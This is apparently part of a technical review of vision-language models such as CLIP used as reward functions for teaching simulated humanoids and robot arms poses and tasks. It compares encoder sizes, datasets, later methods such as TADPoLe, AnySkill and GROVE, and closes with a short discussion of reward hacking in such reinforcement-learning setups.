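The four models also differ in more than size, most obviously in the case of RN50. It has a different type of image encoder from the other three and was trained for less time on a different, smaller dataset. Any of these differences could explain why its rewards were worst.

Cherti and colleagues show how much the dataset can matter. They compared OpenAI's ViT-L-14 with an OpenCLIP model of the same architecture. The two were about equally good on ImageNet, at 75.5% and 75.2%. They differed greatly on image retrieval, where the model gets a caption and has to rank a collection of photographs by how well they match it. This is closer than classification to what a CLIP reward has to do. The table shows how often the right photograph came in the top five:

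| Encoder | Dataset | Correct photograph in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-L-14 | OpenAI's private pairs | 61.1% |
| ViT-L-14 | LAION-2B | 71.1% |
| ViT-H-14 | LAION-2B | 73.4% |
| ViT-bigG-14 | LAION-2B | 74.9% |

Changing the data and training improved retrieval by ten points without changing the model size. Going from ViT-L-14 to ViT-bigG-14, which has six times as many parameters, improved it by less than four points. Cherti and colleagues also found that retrieval improves faster with compute for models trained on LAION data, while classification improves faster for OpenAI's models. They attribute this to the datasets, because the architectures were the same and differences in batch size had little effect.

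So some of RN50's disadvantage may come from OpenAI's data, and it probably doesn't belong on the same line as the others. The central result doesn't depend on RN50, because the other three encoders share an architecture and a dataset, and the change from failure to success happens between two of them.

Even so, those two models differed in training as well as size. For ViT-bigG-14, Wortsman and his colleagues doubled the batch size to 160,000 pairs and used a higher learning rate. They left out half of each picture for the first 32 billion pairs, then trained on whole pictures in three shorter runs. One run used a subset of LAION-2B filtered for attractive images. The final model averages the parameters from the three runs. It scores 80.1% on ImageNet, while none of the three scored above 79.5%.

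The new recipe probably didn't give ViT-bigG-14 a special advantage, at least on ImageNet and retrieval. Before the team announced the model, Cherti and colleagues had fitted a curve to their smaller models and used it to predict how a model of that size would do. For a model trained on 34 billion pairs, they predicted 80.5% on ImageNet and 75.7% on retrieval. The real model reached 80.1% and 74.9%, no better than its size would suggest. The recipe could still have affected how it scores a computer-drawn humanoid, but there's no particular reason to think so.

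### Seeds, settings and four points on a line

With only two training runs per encoder, a failure could be bad luck. If ViT-H-14 could teach kneeling in three runs out of ten, both runs would fail 49% of the time. The three smaller encoders together give stronger evidence, with no reported success in six runs. That would happen about 12% of the time if each run had a 30% chance of success, and under 2% of the time if each had a 50% chance. This supports the claim that small encoders are unreliable for teaching kneeling, but it doesn't show that ViT-H-14 in particular can't do it.

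The learning algorithm's settings may also have favoured one encoder. Rocamonde and colleagues tuned them on the kneeling task but don't say which encoder they used. SAC gives a bonus for random behaviour, so settings that work well for an encoder with large differences in score might work badly for one with small differences. If they tuned with ViT-bigG-14, the other encoders started at a disadvantage. A fair comparison would tune the settings separately for each encoder.

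The same SAC settings worked on four other poses, so they don't seem to depend on the exact scale of the scores. More importantly, the smaller encoders also do worse on EPIC distance, which doesn't involve SAC. Bad settings could explain why a decent reward failed to produce kneeling, but not why the reward agreed less well with the labels.

The trend in EPIC distance is based on only four points. If size had no effect and the order were random, there would still be a one in 24 chance that each larger encoder did better than the one before it. Without RN50, which leaves three points, the chance is one in six. The paper also reports no margin of error for the distances, and all four depend on the same set of frames from a ViT-bigG-14 run.

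Rocamonde and colleagues' best evidence is a set of histograms, one per encoder, that plot the CLIP rewards of kneeling frames and other frames separately. The two groups move further apart with each increase in encoder size. This makes it less likely that the trend comes from a few odd frames, and fits the explanation that larger encoders better distinguish kneeling from other positions. But the histograms use the same frames and rewards as the EPIC distances, so they explain the trend without independently confirming it. A second set of labelled frames, for another pose, would have been stronger evidence.

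Despite these objections, the narrow result holds for this scene, prompt and procedure. The humanoid learned to kneel with the reward from ViT-bigG-14, but not in two runs with each smaller encoder. Size is the most likely reason, since it is the main difference among the OpenCLIP models and the reward improved with each increase in size. The straight line and the sharp transition are much less certain.

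### Choosing an encoder in practice

Anyone training a humanoid with CLIP rewards can first compare encoders on labelled pictures. Each run in the 2023 study required CLIP to encode ten million pictures, so training twice with each of four encoders would take 80 million encodings. Scoring 3,200 labelled pictures with all four takes 12,800 encodings, and one person can label the pictures in under three hours at three seconds each.

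The main difficulty is getting pictures of the goal pose, because a person choosing an encoder has no trained policy to produce them. They could instead set the humanoid's joints by hand, as in the check proposed earlier for crossed arms. The other pictures should include random movement and every pose they can think of that nearly matches the goal.

Average separation alone can be misleading. In the invented example, encoder C had a better EPIC distance than A and B but would have produced the same crouching humanoid. The comparison should therefore also check whether the goal pose scores above the highest-scoring wrong pose, by enough to stand out from the variation between frames. If it doesn't, a training run with that encoder will probably be wasted. If it does, a short run makes sense next, because the policy may find a wrong pose that nobody thought of. Frames of that pose can then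 be added to the labelled set and the encoders compared again.

The encoder size a CLIP reward needs depends on the picture and on how well the encoder was trained, so the 2023 study does not show that 2.5 billion parameters are always necessary. In the original Humanoid-v4 scene, kneeling succeeded only 36% of the time. That figure almost certainly comes from ViT-bigG-14, since the smaller encoders scored 0% even in the improved scene. Even ViT-bigG-14 was therefore not reliably large enough until the colours and camera were changed, and a still clearer picture might make ViT-H-14 large enough for kneeling. As for training, *An Inverse Scaling Law for CLIP Training* describes a model of the same size as ViT-H-14 that matches it on ImageNet with about a fourteenth of the training compute.

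## Other humanoid experiments: is the largest encoder enough, and is it needed?

In their abstract, Rocamonde and colleagues call CLIP rewards "remarkably robust as long as the VLM is large enough". If so, ViT-bigG-14 should also be able to teach kneeling to a different humanoid with a different learning algorithm. Their comparison of four encoders also raises the question of whether a small encoder would be enough if the humanoid had some other help. Three later studies bear on these questions, although none varies encoder size.

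### The CLIP reward on a second humanoid

Luo, He and colleagues (2024), in *Text-Aware Diffusion for Policy Learning*, proposed a new reward called TADPoLe and trained policies with the CLIP reward for comparison. They chose ViT-bigG-14 because it had done best in the 2023 study. Their humanoid comes from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated bodies and tasks. The suite has a true reward for standing, based on how straight the spine is, so they could score that task without human judges:

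| Reward used in training | Return under the true reward |
|---|---|
| True reward | 287.68 (± 4.64) |
| TADPoLe | 254.43 (± 8.76) |
| CLIP (ViT-bigG-14) | 247.05 (± 16.90) |
| LIV | 11.27 |
| Text2Reward | 10.50 |

LIV is a CLIP-based model fine-tuned on robot videos, and Text2Reward uses a language model (here GPT-3.5) to write the reward as code. The figures in brackets are standard deviations over five training runs.

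Policies trained on the CLIP reward earned 86% as much as policies trained on the true reward. This is stronger evidence than the 100% success rate for standing reported in 2023. The scores near 10 show that this humanoid doesn't stay upright by default, so the CLIP reward must have taught it something. The average also covers all five runs, while Rocamonde and colleagues judged only the best of four.

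The other poses have no true reward. Luo and colleagues paid 25 people to watch one video of each final policy and decide whether it matched the prompt. These are the shares who said yes:

| Prompt | CLIP (ViT-bigG-14) | LIV | Text2Reward | TADPoLe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a person in lotus position" | 52% | 28% | 4% | 60% |
| "a person doing splits" | 64% | 88% | 0% | 84% |
| "a person kneeling" | 48% | 4% | 0% | 64% |
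| "a dog standing" (a simulated dog) | 16% | 0% | 40% | 84% |

In their main results, Luo and colleagues count a policy as successful if most participants accepted it. By this rule, the CLIP reward succeeded on the lotus position and the splits but failed on kneeling. However, the lotus position got 13 of the 25 votes and kneeling got 12, and the margin of error for 25 people is about 20 percentage points either way.

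It is fairer to say that all three CLIP policies divided the viewers. The percentages measure opinions about one video, not the share of episodes that succeeded. The participants never saw a humanoid placed in a perfect kneel, so we don't know how many would have accepted that.

LIV's results also show that a model's score on one pose can be a poor guide to its score on another. LIV got the highest score on the splits, 88%, but almost nothing for kneeling or standing. Luo and colleagues don't give the size of its encoder, so we can't tell from this result whether a small encoder is enough for the splits.

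### Why the rerun limits the 2023 result

Almost everything except the formula for the reward differed between the two studies:

| | 2023 study | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Body | Humanoid-v4 | DeepMind Control Suite humanoid |
| Changes to the scene | New colours and a fixed camera | Green grass and blue sky |
| Prompt | "a humanoid robot kneeling" | "a person kneeling" |
| Learning algorithm | SAC | TD-MPC |
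| Discount | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Length of training | 10 million steps | 2 million steps |
| Length of an episode | 100 steps | 300 steps |
| Policy judged | The one with the highest CLIP reward | The last one in training |
| Judges | One co-author, watching 100 episodes | 25 strangers, watching one video |
| Standard for kneeling | Both knees on the floor for at least half the steps | Whether the video fits the prompt |

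TD-MPC learns to predict the effects of its actions and uses these predictions to plan a few steps ahead. Such methods often need fewer training steps than SAC, so the rerun may have had more than a fifth as much useful training, but it may still have stopped too early for the humanoid to learn to kneel. With the TADPoLe reward, the humanoid first learned to get down on all fours and knelt on one knee only by the end of training. That policy would have failed under the 2023 rules.

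Judging the last policy could also have hurt the CLIP reward's results, since a run can get worse after its best point. The longer episodes give the humanoid more time to fall over, and a viewer who sees it kneel and then topple may well judge that it failed. We can't tell which of these differences mattered, because Luo and colleagues changed them all together.

The rerun therefore counts against the broader claim of robustness. If a large encoder were enough by itself, more than half the viewers should have been convinced with a different body and a simpler prompt. The rerun doesn't refute the narrower finding that ViT-bigG-14 taught one humanoid to kneel in one scene.

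The body and the learning algorithm can't be the whole explanation, because TADPoLe used the same ones. In the clearest case, 21 of 25 people judged the dog to be standing when it was trained with TADPoLe, compared with four when it was trained with the CLIP reward. But TADPoLe had an advantage in tuning, because Luo and colleagues chose its settings by testing them on the humanoid's standing and walking tasks. They don't describe similar tuning for the CLIP reward.

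They also tested both rewards on 12 tasks with a simulated robot arm, adding each to a reward given only for completing the task. The completion reward alone gave an average success rate of 50.6%. Adding TADPoLe lowered it to 42.2%, and adding the CLIP reward lowered it to 20.8%. A reward from a large encoder can evidently lower the success rate when it favours something other than completing the task.

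Luo and colleagues may have used a smaller encoder than the one they name. They say ViT-bigG-14 has about 1.3 billion parameters, but it has 2.54 billion. Their figure is much closer to the size of the similarly named ViT-g-14. They probably just gave the wrong number, since they say they picked the best encoder from the 2023 study. But if they loaded the smaller model, the rerun doesn't test whether the largest encoder is enough.

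### A reward from an image generator

TADPoLe replaces CLIP with Stable Diffusion 2.1, a diffusion model that generates pictures from text. It learned by predicting the random noise added to pictures, using their captions as hints. To generate a picture, it starts from noise and removes a little at a time.

TADPoLe uses the same ability to score a picture that already exists. At each step, the program renders the humanoid and adds random noise $\epsilon_0$ to the frame. The model then predicts this noise twice, once with the prompt ($\hat\epsilon_{\text{prompt}}$) and once without it ($\hat\epsilon_{\text{none}}$). The program computes two quantities from the predictions:

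$$A = \|\hat\epsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \hat\epsilon_{\text{none}}\|^2$$

$$B = \|\hat\epsilon_{\text{none}} - \epsilon_0\|^2 - \|\hat\epsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \epsilon_0\|^2$$

$A$ measures how much the prompt changes the prediction. If the noisy frame still looks somewhat like a kneeling person, the words "a person kneeling" give the model something definite to sharpen. $B$ measures how much the prompt improves the prediction, and it's negative if the prompt makes the prediction worse. The reward is

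$$f(2000A) + f(200B), \qquad f(z) = \text{sign}(z)\,\ln(1+|z|)$$

where $f$ compresses large values so that neither term becomes extreme. Here is how the reward works for two frames with invented values:

| Frame | $A$ | Error without the prompt | Error with the prompt | $B$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kneeling | 0.0004 | 0.0300 | 0.0295 | 0.0005 | 0.68 |
| Standing | 0.0001 | 0.0300 | 0.0302 | −0.0002 | 0.14 |

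The noise has to be moderate. With very little noise, the model can restore the frame without the prompt, and with too much, the pose disappears and the model fills in a general scene regardless of the prompt. In both cases the two predictions are nearly the same, so $A$ is small even for a frame that fits the prompt.

$A$ could also be large for the wrong reason, because a prompt can pull the prediction away from what the frame shows. When Luo and colleagues gave the model noisy frames of a fallen dog and the prompt "a dog walking", its prediction shifted toward an upright dog. $B$ is meant to catch such cases, but its weight is only a tenth of $A$'s.

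Stable Diffusion 2.1 has about 1.29 billion parameters, half as many as ViT-bigG-14, yet viewers preferred its results on every pose. This may be because a model that draws kneeling people has to represent where the knees go, whereas CLIP only has to match a picture with its caption and can often do that from the setting or the clothes. That explanation is a conjecture, but the results do show that a larger model of one type does not always give a better reward than a smaller model of another.

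TADPoLe also seems to work for hand positions. Trained on "a person standing with hands on hips", the humanoid learned to stand after about 1.5 million steps and had its hands on its hips by the end of training. Changing the prompt to "hands above head" produced a different pose. Luo and colleagues checked these policies only by eye and didn't train with the CLIP reward on the same prompts. Since a humanoid trained with ViT-bigG-14 had already put its hands on its hips in 64% of episodes, the result doesn't show that TADPoLe is better at teaching this pose. They don't report trying crossed arms or standing on one leg.

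Luo and colleagues warn that the random noise can also make runs with the same prompt produce different behaviour. They add that TADPoLe may attend to the noun and ignore the rest of the prompt, which is a problem because a humanoid that does nothing still looks like "a person".

### A small encoder with learned human movement

*AnySkill* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used CLIP rewards from a much smaller encoder, OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32. (Jieming Cui, who led this work, is a different person from Yuchen Cui, who led the earlier kitchen experiments.) ViT-B/32 has about 150 million parameters, roughly a seventeenth as many as ViT-bigG-14 and a third as many as ViT-L-14, which failed to teach kneeling in the 2023 study.

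AnySkill first trains a controller to imitate 93 recordings of human movements, including walking, dancing, kicking and greeting. A second network learns to distinguish the controller's movements from the recorded ones, and the controller earns reward when the second network fails. Each movement gets a code of 64 numbers. After four days of training on one GPU, the controller can turn a code into a lifelike movement, and it stays fixed from then on.

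They then train a separate policy for each prompt. Instead of choosing torques, this policy chooses a new code six times a second. Its reward is

$$w_c\,\cos(\text{frame}, \text{prompt}) + w_s\,e^{-4\|z-\hat z\|}$$

where $z$ is the chosen code, $\hat z$ is a code from the recorded movements, and $w_c$ and $w_s$ are weights. The first term is the plain CLIP reward. The second rewards the policy for staying close to movements the controller has learned.

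The researchers also cut failing episodes short, restarting if the humanoid's head drops below 15 centimetres and usually if the CLIP score falls eight times in a row. They use GPT-4 to rewrite vague prompts as descriptions of a single pose, so "kick" becomes "left leg forward, right leg retreats".

To test the system, Cui and colleagues asked 24 online workers to rate five behaviours from 0 to 10. The five included raising both arms, throwing a ball and sitting with folded legs. These are the average ratings for success:

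| Version of AnySkill | Success rating |
|---|---|
| Full system | 6.16 |
| Without early restarts | 5.05 |
| Without rewritten prompts | 3.06 |
| With the regularized CLIP reward from the 2023 study | 3.15 |

So a small encoder can produce behaviour that people rate as moderately successful. The ratings can't be compared with the 2023 success rates, since a 6 out of 10 might mean a good pose held briefly or a poor one held throughout. Kneeling also wasn't among the five behaviours.

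Rewriting the prompts made the largest difference. This is surprising because describing the limbs made pose recognition worse in Tang and Jacob's photographs, including for a ViT-B/32 model. The results may differ because the tasks do. Although "do yoga" is a good label for a photograph, it is a poor training goal because dozens of poses fit it and the humanoid can drift between them. It would help to know whether the workers saw the original or the rewritten prompts, since a humanoid can satisfy "raised arm bent at the elbow" without waving.

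The last row comes closest to testing regularization with a small encoder, which the 2023 study didn't do. The regularized reward was rated about half as high as AnySkill's own. Cui and colleagues don't give the regularization strength or say whether they kept the term for staying near recorded movements, so the comparison is weak evidence that regularization itself lowered the rating. It also doesn't support the idea that small encoders benefit from regularization in training.

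### Adding rules written by a language model

Cui, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GROVE*, kept the ViT-B/32 encoder and the controller trained on human movement, and added a reward function written by a language model. They gave OpenAI's o1-preview the names of the humanoid's joints and a description of the task, and asked it to write the function in code. The total reward is a weighted sum of this function's output and a CLIP reward.

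The written rewards can be badly wrong. For "boxing with two arms", o1-preview wrote a function that rewards the humanoid for keeping its hands close to its torso and to each other. When both hands are 0.3 metres from the torso and 0.2 metres apart, the reward is 0.27. If one hand then punches forward, to 0.7 metres from the torso and 0.6 metres from the other hand, the reward falls to 0.10. A humanoid trained only on this function would hold up its fists and never punch.

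The CLIP reward is meant to catch mistakes like this. It counts towards the total, and the system requests new code if the CLIP score falls for eight steps in a row and ends up below 0.1.

GROVE also replaces rendering during training with a small network called Pose2CLIP, which predicts the image embedding from the joint angles, much like the network that Cachet and colleagues trained. To build it, the researchers rendered 1.7 million poses from five angles each in Blender, a realistic 3D rendering program. They then averaged the five CLIP embeddings for each pose and trained the network to reproduce the average.

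Thirty participants rated how well the humanoid carried out five instructions, such as "conduct the orchestra" and "position body in a shape of 'C'". The ratings run from 0 to 10:

| Reward | Task completion | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP on the simulator's own pictures | 6.11 | 59 minutes |
| Written code only, without revision | 6.62 | 20 minutes |
| Pose2CLIP only | 6.79 | 16 minutes |
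| CLIP on the simulator's own pictures, plus code | 6.95 | 47 minutes |
| Pose2CLIP plus code | 7.92 | 7 minutes |

The full system did best with an encoder that is tiny by comparison with ViT-bigG-14. However, code with no CLIP reward at all scored slightly higher than CLIP alone. Much of the success must therefore come from the controller, which all five versions shared. There are no margins of error for the ratings, so the smaller differences may not mean much. (The abstract claims a 25.7% improvement in task completion, but the improvement from 6.11 to 7.92 is about 30%.)

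Pose2CLIP's gain probably has more to do with the pictures than with the network. Cui and colleagues tested this separately. Twenty-five people rated how well various poses matched various descriptions, and the researchers compared these ratings with CLIP's scores for the same pairs. They rescaled the scores for each description to run from 0 to 1, then measured agreement as

$$1 - \frac{\sqrt{\sum (M - H)^2}}{\sqrt{\sum (M^2 + H^2)}}$$

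where $M$ stands for CLIP's scores and $H$ for the human ratings.

| Method | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Simulator's pictures | 0.37 |
| Simulator's pictures, with the regularized CLIP reward | 0.36 |
| Simulator's pictures, with a red circle around the body | 0.38 |
| Blender pictures | 0.49 |
| Pose2CLIP | 0.48 |

This test compares many poses with one sentence, as a reward does. Realistic pictures improved the agreement with the encoder size unchanged. This supports Rocamonde and colleagues' conjecture that CLIP rewards work better on photorealistic scenes. Regularization again did not help a small encoder.

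It's hard to say how good 0.49 is, because random guessing has no fixed score on this measure. Random scores would get about 0.50 if the human ratings were spread evenly between 0 and 1, but about 0.12 if people gave a 1 to a tenth of the pairs and a 0 to the rest. The ranking of the methods is therefore more informative than the numbers.

A further experiment dropped the pretrained controller. A humanoid learned from scratch to bow at a right angle, and participants rated the result:

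| Reward | Textures | Task completion | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP reward from the 2023 study | Original | 1.66 | 411 minutes |
| CLIP reward from the 2023 study | Improved | 3.48 | 411 minutes |
| GROVE | Original | 6.28 | 47 minutes |

Better textures doubled the rating of the plain CLIP reward, which fits the earlier results on kneeling. Cui and colleagues don't say which encoder they used for that reward, so the comparison can't show that a small encoder with written rules beats ViT-bigG-14. A right-angled bow is also easy to express in code as the angle between torso and legs, and they report no result for the written reward alone.

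### Why other constraints reduce the need for a large encoder

Kneeling still has to earn more than any other pose the humanoid can find, but with other constraints this no longer depends on the CLIP score alone. Let $V$ be the CLIP score of a pose, $L$ the written reward, and $w_V$ and $w_L$ their weights. Ignoring the time it takes to get into position, the best policy holds the goal pose $g$ if

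$$w_V\,[V(g) - V(b)] + w_L\,[L(g) - L(b)] > 0$$

for every other pose $b$ that the humanoid can hold.

There are three ways to make this true. A better encoder raises $V(g)$ relative to $V(b)$. A written rule adds a second difference, which can outweigh a mistake by the encoder. A controller trained on human movement removes many of the poses $b$, so the encoder's scores for them no longer matter.

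In this invented example, the encoder is too weak to teach kneeling. The written rule gives a reward of 0.020 when both knees are on the floor and a smaller reward when they are low but not touching it.

| Pose | CLIP score | Written reward | Total | Can the controller produce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kneeling | 0.276 | 0.020 | 0.296 | Yes |
| Low crouch | 0.280 | 0.005 | 0.285 | Yes |
| Twisted heap with knees on the floor | 0.288 | 0.020 | 0.308 | No |
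| Standing | 0.250 | 0 | 0.250 | Yes |

With CLIP alone, the humanoid learns the twisted heap. Adding the controller rules out the heap, but the crouch still scores higher than kneeling. Adding the written rule without the controller makes kneeling score higher than the crouch, but the heap still scores highest because its knees are on the floor too. With both the controller and the rule, the humanoid learns to kneel with the same weak encoder.

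The 2023 humanoid had neither kind of help. Its policy chose torques directly and could reach any position the joints allowed, so the encoder had to score every other position below the goal. This may be why only the largest encoder worked. If so, the method needs a large encoder when it has no such help, but learning poses from language does not require one in general.

AnySkill needs motion recordings and four days of training before anyone types a prompt. A controller trained on human movement can also make a pose unreachable if the recordings contain nothing like it. AnySkill's head-height rule would end any episode in which the humanoid lay flat on the floor, so it couldn't learn a pose that requires lying flat.

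Pose2CLIP could also fail on strange poses. Only about 2% of its training frames came from policies, and the rest came from collections of human movement. It might therefore predict poorly for contorted, collapsed poses, and a policy without a pretrained controller could find one that the network wrongly scores highly.

### Crossed arms and one-legged standing

There's little direct evidence that these systems do well on the two poses the humanoid failed to learn with ViT-bigG-14, though they might be expected to. Cui and colleagues give no ratings for either pose in the AnySkill experiments. GROVE includes one task with folded arms, apparently over the chest, but Cui and colleagues publish only reward curves for it. Both the written reward and the CLIP reward levelled off sooner when the humanoid trained on the two together than when it trained on one alone. The curves can't show whether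 the arms were crossed, because a humanoid with its hands clasped in front of its chest might earn nearly as much reward. There's no GROVE result for standing on one leg.

Written rules look well suited to both poses. GROVE gives the language model the position of each hand, upper arm and foot. A rule for crossed arms could reward the humanoid when each hand is close to the opposite upper arm, which would exclude hands that only touch in the middle. A rule for standing on one leg could require one foot to be well off the floor. CLIP would then only have to assess whether the overall posture looks right, and the encoder would no longer be needed to tell crossed arms from hanging ones.

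## Will rewards stated in language improve with larger models?

Rocamonde and colleagues expect larger and more capable VLMs to overcome most of the limitations they found and to serve as rewards for a broader range of tasks. They don't set out their reasoning step by step, but the prediction needs four things to be true:

1. A model that matches pictures with sentences better also supplies a better reward.
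2. Models get better at this matching as they grow.
3. The failures came from the model, so a better model would remove them.
4. A better model will still make some errors, but the agent won't exploit them.

If all four hold, a prompt that fails today, such as the one for crossed arms, will work with a newer VLM. Nobody will need to collect labels or write a reward formula, because the laboratories that train VLMs for other purposes will also improve the rewards.

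### Accurate rewards and good policies

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) give direct evidence in *RoboReward* that more accurate rewards train better policies. They fine-tuned a VLM to watch an episode of a simulated robot arm and score its progress from 1 to 5. They saved copies at different stages of this fine-tuning and trained policies with each one. Across three tasks, the accuracy of a copy's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the performance of the policies trained on them.

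This supports the first claim, but the copies all came from one model, so they probably made similar kinds of error and differed mainly in how many they made. Unrelated models with the same average accuracy can make quite different errors, and some kinds may be much easier than others for a learning algorithm to exploit.

### Finding objects in a simulated house

The best independent support for the claim about encoder size came two months after the humanoid paper. In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind trained agents in Playhouse, a simulated home seen in first-person view. The tasks were to find an object, lift it, or put it next to another object. The agents' only reward came from a CLIP model. The simulator also recorded the true score, but the agents never received it.

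Their reward compares each picture with a whole set of possible goals, whereas the humanoid's CLIP reward uses one. If $s_l$ is the picture's similarity to goal $l$ and $\tau$ is a constant, the program computes

$$p_l = \frac{e^{s_l/\tau}}{\sum_{l'} e^{s_{l'}/\tau}}$$

When $p_l$ passes a fixed threshold, the agent gets a reward of 1 and the episode ends. Until then it gets nothing.

Baumli and colleagues tested encoders with 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters. On recorded episodes, the larger encoders had better precision-recall curves, so they could recognise the same share of real successes with fewer false alarms. The agents trained on them also earned higher true returns, on goals that had not appeared in training. Size therefore improved both the reward and the agent, and on many goals instead of one pose. (The comparison mixes two types of image encoder, so size wasn't the only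 difference.)

These improvements appeared at sizes where the humanoid learned nothing, since encoders with up to 986 million parameters had failed to teach it to kneel. Finding objects may simply be easier for a CLIP-type model, and it may also improve more reliably with size. Baumli and colleagues don't test this, but there are reasons to expect it:

- Captions usually name the objects in a photograph and rarely mention where somebody's forearms are. More training on captions should therefore teach a model more about objects than about limbs.
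- An agent looking for a lamp walks up to it until the lamp fills much of the picture. A humanoid that crosses its arms in front of a fixed camera changes only a small part of the picture.
- In Playhouse the wrong answers are mostly other objects. For a pose, they are the same body with its limbs somewhere else.

Cherti and colleagues' tests fit this explanation, since doubling the size of a CLIP model improved its recognition of photographs but not its scores on four spatial tasks.

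Comparing a picture with several goals might also help with poses, even with the same encoder. In the earlier invented example, a picture of crossed arms had a similarity of 0.29 to "arms crossed" and 0.27 to "standing up", while a picture of hanging arms had 0.30 and 0.33, so the CLIP reward for "arms crossed" is higher for the hanging arms. With $\tau = 0.01$, the formula above gives "arms crossed" a probability of 0.88 for the first picture and 0.05 for the second, so a threshold of 0.5 would reward only the correct pose. But the humanoid would get no reward until it happened to cross its arms.

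### Newer encoders and better data

Sun and colleagues' CLIP model has about twice as many parameters as ViT-bigG-14, so trying it on the failed poses would be a natural next test of whether a larger encoder helps.

However, a newer encoder isn't necessarily better at recognising poses, as the results for MetaCLIP 2 and SigLIP on Tang and Jacob's photographs show. Cherti and colleagues' retrieval results also suggest that better data can matter more than size. None of these results comes from training a humanoid, so they don't show whether a newer encoder of any size could teach one to cross its arms.

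### Asking a model for a score

Much of the recent work on rewards from VLMs has moved from CLIP to generative VLMs, which take images and text as input and output text. A researcher can give such a model a video and a description of the task, then ask for a score.

Lee and colleagues tested 22 of them on 2,831 recorded episodes of real robots, with a person checking every correct score. A score of 1 means no progress and 5 means that the robot completed the task perfectly. These are the average errors of some of the models:

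| Model | Parameters | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 8 billion | 0.665 |
| GPT-5 mini | not public | 0.691 |
| GPT-5 | not public | 0.811 |
| RoboReward 4B | 4 billion | 0.845 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | not public | 0.851 |
| Qwen3-VL | 8 billion | 0.892 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | not public | 0.906 |
| Qwen3-VL | 4 billion | 1.032 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3 billion | 1.607 |

Size helps when everything else stays similar: the larger of the two Qwen3-VL models does better than the smaller. But the right training data help more. The RoboReward models are these two models fine-tuned on about 45,000 scored robot episodes, and the smaller one beats the unmodified model twice its size. GPT-5 mini also does better than GPT-5, although it is presumably smaller.

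Failures were the most valuable part of the data. Most robot recordings show successes, so Lee and colleagues created failures from them, either by pairing a video with an instruction the robot had not carried out or by cutting the video off early. Without these examples, the 4-billion-parameter model had an average error of 1.450, which is worse than before fine-tuning. CLIP's training has a similar gap, because the wrong pictures for a caption rarely come close to matching it.

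RoboReward leads partly because its training episodes came from the same collections as the test episodes, though with different task descriptions. On one subset, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a lower error than RoboReward 8B (0.495 versus 0.890). The general-purpose models in the table date from 2025, and their successors may well do better.

A reward stated in language should also give the same score when someone rewords the goal. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) found that it often doesn't. In the paper's opening example, the same video gets a 1 for "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and a 5 for "After picking radish, place in pink bowl".

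They reworded the instructions for 2,390 robot episodes and used three language models to discard any rewording that changed the meaning. The table shows how often a model labeled the same episode a failure under one wording and a success under another. The rewordings in this table turned a description of an action into a description of its result, or the reverse.

| Model | Parameters | Contradictory judgements | Average error |
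|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 8 billion | 25.7% | 1.060 |
| Qwen3-VL | 32 billion | 19.3% | 0.832 |
| Qwen3-VL | 235 billion | 25.7% | 0.906 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 20.7% | 1.131 |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 32.1% | 1.124 |
| RoboReward | 4 billion | 8.6% | 0.456 |
| RoboReward | 8 billion | 11.4% | 0.453 |

The largest Qwen3-VL model contradicted itself as often as one with about a thirtieth of its parameters, and the larger Gemma model did so more often than the smaller one. Models trained to score robots were much more consistent.

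This makes it hard to accept that larger models give better rewards in general. Larger CLIP models did give better rewards in the two studies that compared sizes, and the comparison in Playhouse covered many goals. But size has an uneven effect among generative models, where training on examples of failure has a large effect. Rocamonde and colleagues suggest fine-tuning VLMs for particular environments as a next step, but someone would have to collect and score the examples, which removes part of the appeal of a zero-shot reward.

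These tests all involve robots handling objects, so they don't show whether a generative VLM can tell crossed arms from hanging ones, or whether it could teach a humanoid either pose. A first test that takes little compute would be to have such a model score the hand-posed pictures proposed earlier. Training a humanoid with it would take more, but a model that scores whole episodes would need to give only 100,000 scores in a run as long as those of 2023, where CLIP had to give ten million.

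### Failures that a better model would leave in place

The claim that the model caused the failures is doubtful for standing on one leg, where the humanoid's round feet may be the cause. More generally, experiments with true rewards show how much a better VLM could achieve.

Lee and colleagues trained a real robot arm on two tasks, using scores from a person, from RoboReward 8B or from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. These are the success rates over 20 trials:

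| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

With the toy monkey, Gemini's scoring was clearly the main problem, since the success rate was 65 percentage points higher with a person's scores. But a quarter of the attempts still failed with the person's scores. A VLM that agreed perfectly with people would presumably reach the same limit, which comes from the learning algorithm, the robot or the length of training.

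*FuRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports worse results on ten simulated robot-arm tasks from a collection called Meta-world. Policies trained only on an image-text similarity like the humanoid's CLIP reward never succeeded at any of the tasks, with or without goal-baseline regularization. Policies trained on the simulator's own signal, which gives 1 for success and 0 otherwise, succeeded 37% of the time on average. All eight methods in the comparison scored 0% on two of the tasks, inserting a peg and moving an object to a target.

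The true signal is always correct, but it gives no reward until the robot has completed the task by chance. A better VLM would help here only if it also gave more reward as the robot got closer to completing the task. The humanoid may also need such partial rewards to learn to move its arms from hanging to crossed.

### When the agent exploits the errors

The early evidence on reward hacking was encouraging. The humanoid researchers saw signs of it with smaller CLIP models but not with larger ones, and were somewhat surprised to find so little. Baumli and colleagues found none within their training budget, although their agents always earned somewhat less true reward than the CLIP reward indicated.

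How much reward hacking researchers find depends on what they count as hacking. A humanoid that gets a high reward for "arms crossed" while its arms hang at its sides is reward hacking, though Rocamonde and colleagues describe this as a limit of CLIP's capability. A bizarre contortion would look more like cheating, but both happen because CLIP gives a high reward to the wrong pose.

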